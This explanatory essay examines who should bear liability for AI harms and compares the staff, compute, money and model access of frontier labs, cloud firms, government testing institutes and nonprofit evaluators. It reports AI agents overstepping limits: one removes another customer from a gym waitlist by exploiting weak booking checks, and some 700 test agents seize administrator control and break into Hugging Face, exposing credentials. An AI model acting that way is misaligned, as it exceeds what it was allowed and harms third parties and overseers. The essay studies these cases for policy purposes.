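# Developer liability for AI harms: who has the engineers, compute and money to address them

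## Background: what liability does, and four kinds of responsibility

Developer liability for AI harms is the legal duty of an organisation that trains an AI model, or controls its trained parameters, to pay for harm the model causes. Governments can also assign responsibility for such harm by setting safety rules, fining companies or repairing damage at public expense. The choice between these approaches depends on resources as well as law, because a few companies have far more engineers, money and compute (the computing power needed to train, run and test a model) than the nonprofits and public offices that try to monitor them.

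A small incident in Australia in August 2026 involved most of the parties. A man whom the press named only as Andrew asked an AI agent, a program that lets a model act on websites and other software, to book his gym classes and then move him up a waiting list. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found that the booking software lacked adequate checks on who could cancel a place, removed another customer from the waiting list and moved Andrew from fourth to third. It could not put the other customer back. Most of this account comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted him.

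The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists four candidates for who should have acted: Andrew, the makers of OpenClaw (the open-source agent software he was running), Anthropic (whose Claude model reportedly did the reasoning), and the gym. The agent itself is not a candidate because, as the lawyer Hayden Delaney put it, "Only a legal person can be liable at law." If a business had run the agent on a cloud company's servers, the cloud company would have been a candidate too. Within a day of the first press report, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security and intelligence agency, advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and software makers to scan their products for vulnerabilities (ASD, 2026). The advice was sensible, but it did not help the customer who had lost a place.

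### The chain from developer to bystander

AI products usually pass through several hands. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that starts with the developer, which trains the model. A deployer adapts the model for a particular use, often on a cloud company's infrastructure, and there may be several deployers in a row. A user then sets it to work. At the far end is the recipient, who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. (Many writers use "deployer" more loosely, for any business or person that puts a model to use in a product or task. In that sense Andrew was one.)

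Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the models for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their purposes best but may never hear about a flaw that the developer found months earlier, sometimes because of commercial secrecy. In other cases nobody knows about the risk, because it arises only when two companies' components are combined.

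Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, conclude that putting the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things it neither knows about nor controls. They would keep the regulated user as the main responsible party but also hold developers and deployers responsible according to what each contributed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes dividing the system into layers, from compute upward, and holding whoever controls a failed layer liable. Developers could still bear a large share of liability under either approach. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contribute.

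### Four duties

Responsibility for a harmful AI system can mean any of four duties: to prevent the harm, to do the research that prevention needs, to repair the damage, or to pay for it. An incident in July 2026 shows why it helps to distinguish them. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million developers use. The agents extracted files and exposed credentials.

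Preventing this was mostly up to OpenAI. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a 64-day timeline from the company's own disclosures. Staff saw disallowed internet access on 26 May. On 5 July an alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI applied partial fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began three days later. Only OpenAI could have called off the tests, though Hugging Face could perhaps have had stronger defences. OpenAI researchers later urged defenders in general to look harder for their own weaknesses.

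OpenAI (2026) gave part of the research to METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, which assessed how the models had behaved. An outside assessor has less reason to favor the company, but also less access to information. The resulting report acknowledged that it did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how far the compromise extended.

At least part of the repair fell to the victim, since the owner of a computer system has to replace its own exposed passwords and keys. As for payment, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This is an unusual damages claim because OpenAI would provide computing power instead of money, mostly for research and future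 prevention. A court adding up Hugging Face's losses might arrive at a very different figure.

So someone can believe that OpenAI should pay without believing that it should investigate itself or rebuild somebody else's servers.

### Three reasons for imposing a duty

A particular body may owe one of these duties because it caused the harm, profited from the activity that produced it, or is able to help. These reasons are adapted from philosophers' work on climate change, where the countries that caused the damage, the ones that grew rich from it and the ones able to help are not always the same. Mintz-Woo discusses three familiar principles: the polluter pays, the beneficiary pays, or whoever is able to pay does so. Caney (2009) gives the polluter-pays principle an important role but finds three limitations in it, and goes on to consider ability to pay.

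In the Hugging Face case, all three fall on OpenAI, which is why that case feels easy. In the gym case, they fall on different parties. Andrew's request, the agent's method and the faulty booking software all contributed to the harm. Andrew got the better place in the queue, and the companies selling the model and the booking software earn money from such use. Whoever ran the booking system was probably best able to restore the lost place.

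The reasons also suit some duties better than others. Ability is a good ground for asking an organization to prevent or study harm, because those without it do both badly. It is a weaker ground for making a rich company compensate the victims of a model it had no involvement with. Ordinary liability law is mostly consistent with this, since a claimant must show a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. Legislatures can loosen that requirement. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the US vaccine injury fund, which makes roughly 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine caused the injury. The paper treats such a fund as a complement to fault-based liability.

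### What liability law is for

Liability has two aims, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the cost of an injury from the person who suffered it to someone the law holds responsible. Deterrence works before an injury happens, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

A simple example shows how liability is supposed to deter harm. Suppose a developer can spend $1 million on a safeguard that removes a 5% chance of a $50 million loss to strangers. The expected harm is $2.5 million, so society is better off with the safeguard. A developer that will never have to pay for the loss saves $1 million by leaving out the safeguard, but for one that must pay, adding it is cheaper. The calculation is harder when several parties could each reduce the harm. Drawing on the economics of accident law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)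 warns that a rule exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest in prevention.

A public fund can compensate people without making any company more careful, and a fine paid to the state may deter companies while leaving the victim with nothing. A lawsuit can also concern the duty to prevent harm and seek no compensation. In September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers, and that its founder hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops models.

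What a claimant has to prove depends on the legal standard, and three standards matter here.

**Negligence** makes a person or company liable only for harm that comes from a failure to take reasonable care. When a customer slips on a spilled drink, the shop is liable if it left the spill there all morning, but probably not if it mopped up at once and put out a sign. For an AI developer, the argument would be over whether its testing, safeguards and monitoring were reasonable.

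**Product liability** applies to makers and sellers of defective goods, such as a kettle with a faulty switch that burns its owner. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) cautions that product liability in the United States mixes standards, some strict and some close to negligence, and that courts there have seldom treated stand-alone software as a product. A revised EU directive, which takes effect in December 2026, expressly covers defective software.

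**Strict liability** makes defendants pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. Someone who stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage if they explode, even if they were stored impeccably. Courts have been slow to extend strict liability to new activities, and whether it should cover AI development is disputed.

### Three kinds of harm

A liability rule that works well for one kind of AI harm may do little for another, and the most useful way to classify these harms is by who gets hurt and how badly.

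Some harm falls on the user. By August 2026 OpenAI faced about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT, its chatbot, had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Users at least have some dealings with the company. They accept its terms, can read its warnings and can stop using the product, although a child or a person in crisis may not meaningfully do any of these things.

Other harm falls on a third party, such as Hugging Face or the customer on the gym's waiting list. Contracts between developers and deployers can divide losses between those companies, but they do not protect third parties. A third party also cannot reward a careful developer by buying its product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this a typical market failure,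 in which the cost of developing a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Its example is a person whose likeness is used to make sexual images without consent.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when a catastrophe is too large for any one firm to pay for. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that prompts its model to write a computer worm during testing and loses control of it, and the worm spreads to millions of machines. A company can pay out only what it has, so damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra. In the arithmetic above, a developer with $10 million in assets would put its expected loss at $500,000 and skip the $1 million safeguard. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large losses because they consider full liability unfair or undesirable.

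A few harms don't fit this framework well. Election interference, for instance, may injure a whole society without causing any one person a loss they could sue over. Such harms have to be addressed mainly through regulation.

### The candidates

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose models, and only they can change how these models are trained, alter their safeguards or halt a test. They also hold the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public.

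Some large technology firms, such as Google and Meta, train frontier models themselves, while Microsoft and Amazon also host and finance other companies' AI. A cloud host can cut off a customer's service, and a firm of this size can usually pay a judgment that would ruin a start-up, but neither ability shows that the firm did anything wrong.

Nonprofits are useful mainly for their independence. They test models, investigate incidents and occasionally go to court, but they generally depend on developers for access and have little money to compensate anyone.

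Government bodies can compel companies to act. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries. Other offices do technical work. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models. Governments can also create compensation funds, or pay for repairs when no company can.

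### How unsettled the law is

Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims can already sue under it, but they may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially when companies do not publish full information on how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself warns that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

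The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises its conclusion that contract, negligence and other established doctrines can largely deal with these harms without a special AI regime. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by drafters Lavy, Munden and colleagues, confines the statement to harms that nobody caused deliberately. Victims may still lose claims against developers. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

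Liability therefore depends heavily on what counts as foreseeable. If courts look at the exact steps an agent took, developers will often escape liability, because hardly anyone could have predicted those steps. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start from the company's decisions instead. They deny that the Hugging Face intrusion was an unforeseeable escape, since OpenAI had loosened its own rules for some of the work. Their approach seems better suited to this case, where the company had seen several warnings before the intrusion began. It will help less where the developer had no warning and a stranger three contracts away gave the agent its task. A 2025 California law already stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

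## Counting the resources: engineers, compute, money and access

The four duties require different resources. Preventing harm and doing safety research take engineers, compute and access to the model. Repair takes engineers and the cooperation of whoever runs the damaged system, and compensation takes money.

These resources are hard to compare because public figures come in three kinds. Cash is what an organisation holds on a given day. Revenue, spending and government budgets are flows over a quarter or a year. A compute commitment is a promise to buy computing power, usually over several years. The ratio of a company's $800 billion in commitments to a public office's annual budget of $15 million is enormous but means very little. Comparisons should use figures of the same kind, covering the same length of time, and date each one, because some of these numbers double within months.

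### Frontier AI companies

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine because the company applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026. US regulators require a disclosure document before such a sale, and Anthropic's is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). From that filing, Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money on hand at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised in total. The difference may be longer-term investments, which Tully's figure would leave out. The lower number is safer for a liability rule because it covers only what the company could turn into cash quickly.

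Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Separately from the filing, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half, of which Anthropic spent only about $480 million on equipment and buildings.

Yet the official accounts for the same six months show a loss of $80 billion. Nearly all of it is an accounting charge that took no money out of the company. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares. These notes count as a debt, and their value rose as the company became more valuable. A law that used reported profit to decide which developers can afford to meet a duty would therefore exempt one of the richest.

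OpenAI's figures are older and come from documents it gave shareholders and investors. Long (2026), in the Chinese-language *Cash Burn and Revenue Both Triple*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, up from $40 billion in December. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Tully's numbers imply that Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the same quarter, so the two companies were then of similar size. Comparing the latest available quarter for each company would instead make Anthropic look three times as big.

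The companies differ more in where their cash is going. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Long reports that OpenAI forecasts its cash spending will exceed its cash income by $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, the March balance would run out towards the end of 2027 unless OpenAI raised more. It probably can raise more, but a claimant who wins a judgment in 2028 will be relying on investors' willingness to fund the company as well as on its balance sheet.

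Both companies have commitments that are larger than their cash and harder to establish. Tully finds seven Anthropic contracts for computing services and equipment worth $630 billion in total, while Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Long reports that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had agreed to about $665 billion of purchases from cloud companies, running to 2030. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports spending plans that OpenAI presented to investors, which totaled $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. OpenAI can cut these plans if demand disappoints, but a signed contract may oblige it to pay for computers it no longer wants.

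Engineers are harder to count than dollars because companies and public offices define "technical staff" differently. A head count would also understate what a developer can do if its models do much of its engineering. Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI models to help build better ones. Outsiders can pay to use released models for similar work, but they cannot use the models a developer keeps to itself.

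### Large technology firms

Anthropic has caught up with Google in cash holdings, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, generates cash much faster. Alphabet ended 2025 with about $127 billion in cash and marketable securities. Its operations brought in about $165 billion that year, of which it spent about $91 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Even after spending at that rate, it could replace its entire cash holdings in under two years. Anthropic would need more than fifteen years at its early 2026 rate, although its growth should soon make that figure obsolete. An established firm can therefore absorb repeated losses that a newly rich one may not be able to.

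Large technology firms have less money to spare than their profits suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026. That spending takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

Epoch AI, a research group, gives the most detailed public estimates of who has the world's AI compute. It counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By its estimates, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and Meta about 2.3 million, roughly a tenth.

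These numbers are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual work. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that the company had disclosed and an assumed mix of chips. Press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 implied a similar figure. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. The world total is also uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but perhaps 16 million were running, or only 12 million if installation took longer than Epoch AI assumes. On these assumptions, OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the working total, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together had less than half.

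An AI laboratory cannot use all of its parent company's compute. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Search, advertising and other internal systems use some of the rest. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the frontier laboratory, had slightly under half, so it may have had no more compute than OpenAI. Meta also needs many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see.

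OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their data-centre capacity from suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to pay xAI, another competitor, up to $15 billion a year for capacity. A supplier that can cut off a developer's service may therefore also be its rival.

### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI, the American testing office, had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended in September. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates this by adding the $10 million that Congress appropriated and $5 million from a federal technology fund, which is half of a $10 million loan that covered two years. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for more money, includes the same $10 million in a $55 million allocation for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which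 houses CAISI.

IFP then asked what it would cost CAISI to carry out the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigns to it. It sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated the staff for each, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at bodies such as UK AISI. It priced each person at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. The four groups came to $52 million:

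- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to run tests and follow developments in AI
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries
- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government

IFP next added managers and support staff, at roughly one for every six to ten technical people, and 10% for overheads. It then added 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The total was $84 million a year for an "equipped" CAISI, which implies roughly 180 people. A $26 million "limited" version could run basic tests for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but would have little time for industry or other governments.

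IFP wants CAISI to grow, so it has a reason to show that $15 million is too little. But its method is open enough to check, and some of its simplifications work against its case. IFP concedes that using a flat rate for every employee overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The second error may matter more, because CAISI has to recruit from the same pool of people as the companies. By Long's account, OpenAI's share-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $25 million a day, which is more than CAISI had for the year.

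The compute allowance looks like the weakest part of the costing. It is eight per cent of the subtotal, or less than $6 million. At the average price that OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025, this would rent around 350 H100-equivalents for a year, or one for every 5,000 that OpenAI had in December. A tester needs far less compute than a developer, which has to train models and serve customers, but perhaps not that much less. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). It was concerned that low-budget tests can miss what a model can do in a cyberattack. An underfunded tester could then report that a dangerous model is safe, which may be worse than no report.

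CAISI's next budget is unsettled. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out the administration's request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (IFP gives $27 million) and cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Later that month a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money. Some lawmakers wanted a sum closer to the $100 million in an earlier draft bill, but House budget rules capped the amount at $20 million (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*).

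According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the Senate's version has $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate line for CAISI. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published on 19 November, said that negotiations were still under way and that temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December. The federal loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless some of it is left over, CAISI may currently have less money than it had last year.

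Transformer puts the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. If CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, AISI's is nearly $90 million, close to IFP's figure for an equipped CAISI. DSIT (2026), the annual report of the government department that runs AISI, lists more than 100 technical staff, over 30 advanced models tested and access agreements with the major frontier developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low because AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer's ratio implies that CAISI has a few dozen people.

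UK AISI, the larger office, has more publicly known findings than CAISI. The Star reports that UK AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and that it got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Money is only one possible reason for the difference. The White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head four days into the job in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments, so some of its work may not be public.

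IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. This seems the wrong comparison, because the number of frontier models that need testing does not rise with a country's budget. The $84 million figure is easier to defend because IFP built it up from actual tasks.

### Nonprofits and the size of the safety field

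The main nonprofit evaluators have funding closer to CAISI's than to any company's. METR, one of the two groups that examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face intrusion, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. Much of the safety research field relies on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which offered about $40 million for technical work in early 2025. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, the outlet that compared CAISI with UK AISI.

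The OpenAI Foundation could change the scale of this funding. In October 2025 the foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, said it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. It did not say then how it would divide the money. Even a tenth of the total would be more than a hundred times METR's award. However, most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion, so a group that used the foundation's money to investigate OpenAI would have a donor that would lose money if the findings hurt the share price.

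Estimates of how many people work on AI safety are rough. The researcher Stephen McAleese put the worldwide number in 2025 at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy. McAleese listed organisations and estimated the relevant staff at each, which involves guesswork about teams inside companies. This method easily misses academics who spend only part of their time on the subject or who would call it security or robustness. It also counts a newcomer at a small charity the same as a senior researcher with thousands of chips. The true total may well be higher, but unless it is many times higher, the field is still small compared with the AI industry.

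Counting papers gives a similar picture. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022. The count is repeatable because it was done by software, but it depends on which papers the software classifies as safety research. The period also ended just as ChatGPT appeared. Published papers are a poor guide to research inside companies, which don't publish much of their work, on safety or other topics.

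### The resources side by side

The table gives the latest available figures for each body. "Inferred" marks numbers that follow from Transformer's ratios.

| Body | Technical staff | Compute | Money | Access to model weights and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thousands of employees, technical share not comparable | More than 1 million H100-equivalents, mostly rented (end 2025) | $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (October 2026 filing); revenue of $16.8 billion (third quarter 2026) | Full, for its own models |
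| OpenAI | Thousands of employees, technical share not comparable | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents, mostly rented (end 2025) | Over $73 billion in cash and securities (March 2026); revenue of $5.7 billion (first quarter 2026) | Full, for its own models |
| Alphabet (Google) | No comparable count of AI staff | About 5 million H100-equivalents, perhaps half for cloud customers (end 2025) | About $127 billion in cash and securities (end 2025) | Full, for its own models |
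| CAISI | A few dozen staff in all (inferred) | No public figure | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | By voluntary agreement |
| UK AISI | More than 100 (March 2026) | No public figure | Nearly $90 million a year (2026, inferred) | By agreement with the major developers |
| METR | Dozens of staff in all | No public figure | About $17 million from one award (2024) | By agreement, case by case |

### Safety budgets and committed money

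None of these figures shows how much a developer spends on safety, and no company publishes a safety budget that outsiders could compare with another's. OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, according to Long, but that includes training its models. Separating out the safety work would require the companies to share a definition of it. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell to customers such as banks. Securing the weights against theft protects both the public and the company's most valuable asset. One firm could count both as safety spending and report a large budget, while another that did the same work counted neither.

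If a law required developers to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety, companies could meet much of the requirement by relabelling what they already do. It would be easier to check whether a developer had carried out a particular test or paid a particular sum to somebody else.

A company can hold more cash than most governments' research agencies and still have little available for damages, because it has already committed the money to suppliers. Anthropic's $122 billion is larger than almost any damages award, but Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion in contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. These payments fall due over several years, and future revenue should cover many of them. Still, if Anthropic paid a $50 billion judgment out of cash and its growth then slowed, it might struggle to pay its suppliers.

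A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a developer could pay for a disaster. Tully reports an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic, which raised $65 billion from investors in a single round in May 2026. While investors are confident, the company can raise more money than any court is likely to order it to pay. But a disaster that required such a sum would probably also drive investors away. Insurance might cover some of the shortfall, though it has limits too.

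### Why access can matter more than money

If a foundation gave a nonprofit $1 billion to find out whether a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) was dangerous, the nonprofit could hire excellent researchers and send the model millions of questions through the paid service that customers use. It could not buy the weights, the records of how the company trained the model, or the logs of what the model has done for other customers. It could use the money to train its own model, but that would be a different model from the one it was funded to study.

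What outsiders can learn depends on the kind of access they have. With ordinary customer access, they can see how the finished product answers the questions they think to ask. A version with its safeguards removed shows what the underlying model could do if a user got around them. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability is merely hidden. Logs show what happened in a particular case and whether staff had seen it before. Someone injured by an AI agent may need only a few pages of logs and have no use for the weights.

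Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone with enough compute can download and study one without permission. But the download does not include the developer's training records or internal test results, and no single company has the logs of everyone who runs a copy.

Government bodies face the same obstacle. According to IFP, weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that is markedly good at carrying out cyberattacks, the federal agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from such attacks still had no access to it. The agency is far larger than CAISI, but it lacked permission to use the model, and a bigger budget would not obviously have helped.

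CAISI obtained access and seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The office works through voluntary agreements, and no law requires developers or other agencies to act on its findings. UK AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, but it works closely with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. More money would let CAISI run better tests, but would not by itself make developers or agencies act on the results.

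Developers have good reason to be careful about giving outsiders access. Once a thief has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and a nonprofit with a few dozen staff may be easier to break into than the company that trained the model. Logs contain customers' private conversations and business secrets. These risks are a good argument against sending everything to every outsider who asks, but a weaker one against letting a few vetted people work on the company's own machines, where the weights remain.

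Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting such "embedded evaluators" while putting off other measures to slow development until the whole industry adopts them. These evaluators could examine material that grant money can't buy access to. But the company can ask them to leave as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

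## Assigning the duty to prevent harm

Several parties usually have some control over whether an AI system causes harm, so a liability rule has to choose among them. The best-known method comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. He called this party the "cheapest cost avoider", though many writers on AI prefer "least-cost avoider". Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, called Calabresi's book the most important of the previous fifty years on the theory of tort, the branch of law that deals with accidents and other civil wrongs.

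Calabresi wanted to minimise a total cost that includes accidents, precautions against them and running the legal system, rather than just the number of accidents (Schäfer and Schönenberger 1998). The cheapest avoider may be the party that did the damage, the victim or an outsider.

### The least-cost avoider test

The test covers everyone who could make the harm less likely or less severe. For each party, it compares the estimated cost of a precaution with the expected harm the precaution would remove. Precautions that cost more than the harm they remove are ruled out, and the duty goes to the party whose precaution has the greatest net benefit to society.

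Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss to people who have never used it. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The developer can halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $2 million a year. The model also has 1,000 deployers, and each would have to spend $20,000 to protect its own product against the same failure. A government agency could inspect all the deployers for $15 million.

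| Who acts | Yearly cost | Expected harm removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| 1,000 deployers | $20 million | $10 million at most | A loss of at least $10 million |
| Agency | $15 million | $10 million at most | A loss of at least $5 million |

Only the developer's step is worth its cost. The deployers and the agency would lose money even if they removed the risk completely, which is a generous assumption.

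In practice, nobody would know that the yearly chance was 1%. Below 0.4%, even the developer's safeguard would cost more than it saved. Above 3%, the agency's inspections might be worth adding. But the developer gets the most safety per dollar at any probability, so a legislator can be very unsure about the size of a risk and still know to assign the duty to the developer first.

More than one party may be responsible, although the name of the test suggests that there is always just one. After the developer has acted, $5 million of expected harm remains. If the deployers could remove it for less than $5,000 each, they should act too.

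### Why the assignment matters more for strangers

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would take the same precautions whichever of them the law held responsible. One of his examples is a Victorian lawsuit over fumes from a chemical works, which blackened a neighbour's coconut matting because of the bleach the neighbour used. If another bleach cost less than the damage, the neighbour would switch to it whether or not the factory was liable, but a liable factory would pay for the switch.

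The same would be true of the developer and its deployers. If the law put the whole loss on the deployers, they could each offer the developer $3,000 for the safeguard. The developer would collect $3 million for something that cost it $2 million, and the deployers would avoid $5 million in expected losses.

Coase then dropped the assumption that bargaining is free. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the bargain, they leave the law's arrangement in place.

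If an AI system is expected to cause $10 million of harm a year, spread evenly across 100 million people who don't use it, each stands to lose ten cents a year. Most have never heard of the system, so they will not pool their money to buy a safeguard. If the law leaves the loss with them, the developer has no financial reason to install one.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* favours contracts, perhaps negotiated by AI systems, for dividing foreseeable losses between developers and their customers. It suggests that these contracts could also provide compensation for third parties. However, both companies negotiating the contract would save money by keeping that compensation low, so a legislature would probably have to set a minimum.

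### How the answer moves when the facts change

Suppose one of the 1,000 deployers removes the requirement that its agent get approval before moving money, because waiting slows the work. This adds a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million loss, or $2 million a year in expected harm. Restoring the requirement would cost the deployer $50,000 a year in staff time. The developer could prevent the same loss only by vetting how every customer has set up its agents, for perhaps $3 million. The deployer is therefore the least-cost avoider of the risk it added, while the developer remains responsible for the original risk.

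A deployer that gives an agent broad permissions it does not need is in much the same position. But if the developer ships the software with those permissions on by default, most deployers may never notice. One change to the default would protect them all, so the duty moves back to the developer. The general reason, according to *Principles for Product Liability (With Application to AI)*, is that a designer makes a change once, whereas users would have to be careful every time they used the product.

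The same essay treats malicious users differently. Designing against them is hard because they can adapt to each new defence, while they could refrain from malice with almost no effort. This seems right about blame, but liability does little to prevent harm by users whom courts can't reach because they are anonymous or abroad. In those cases, the developer's safeguard may be the only one available, even if it is imperfect.

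Deployers with specialist knowledge are often better placed than the developer to prevent harm. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* gives the example of a brokerage that uses a general-purpose model. The brokerage's compliance team knows securities law, while the developer may not know that its model is giving investment advice. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, considers developers best placed in general but makes an exception for a doctor who knows the error rate of the tool they rely on. Herbosch would hold users more accountable the more able they are to make an informed choice.

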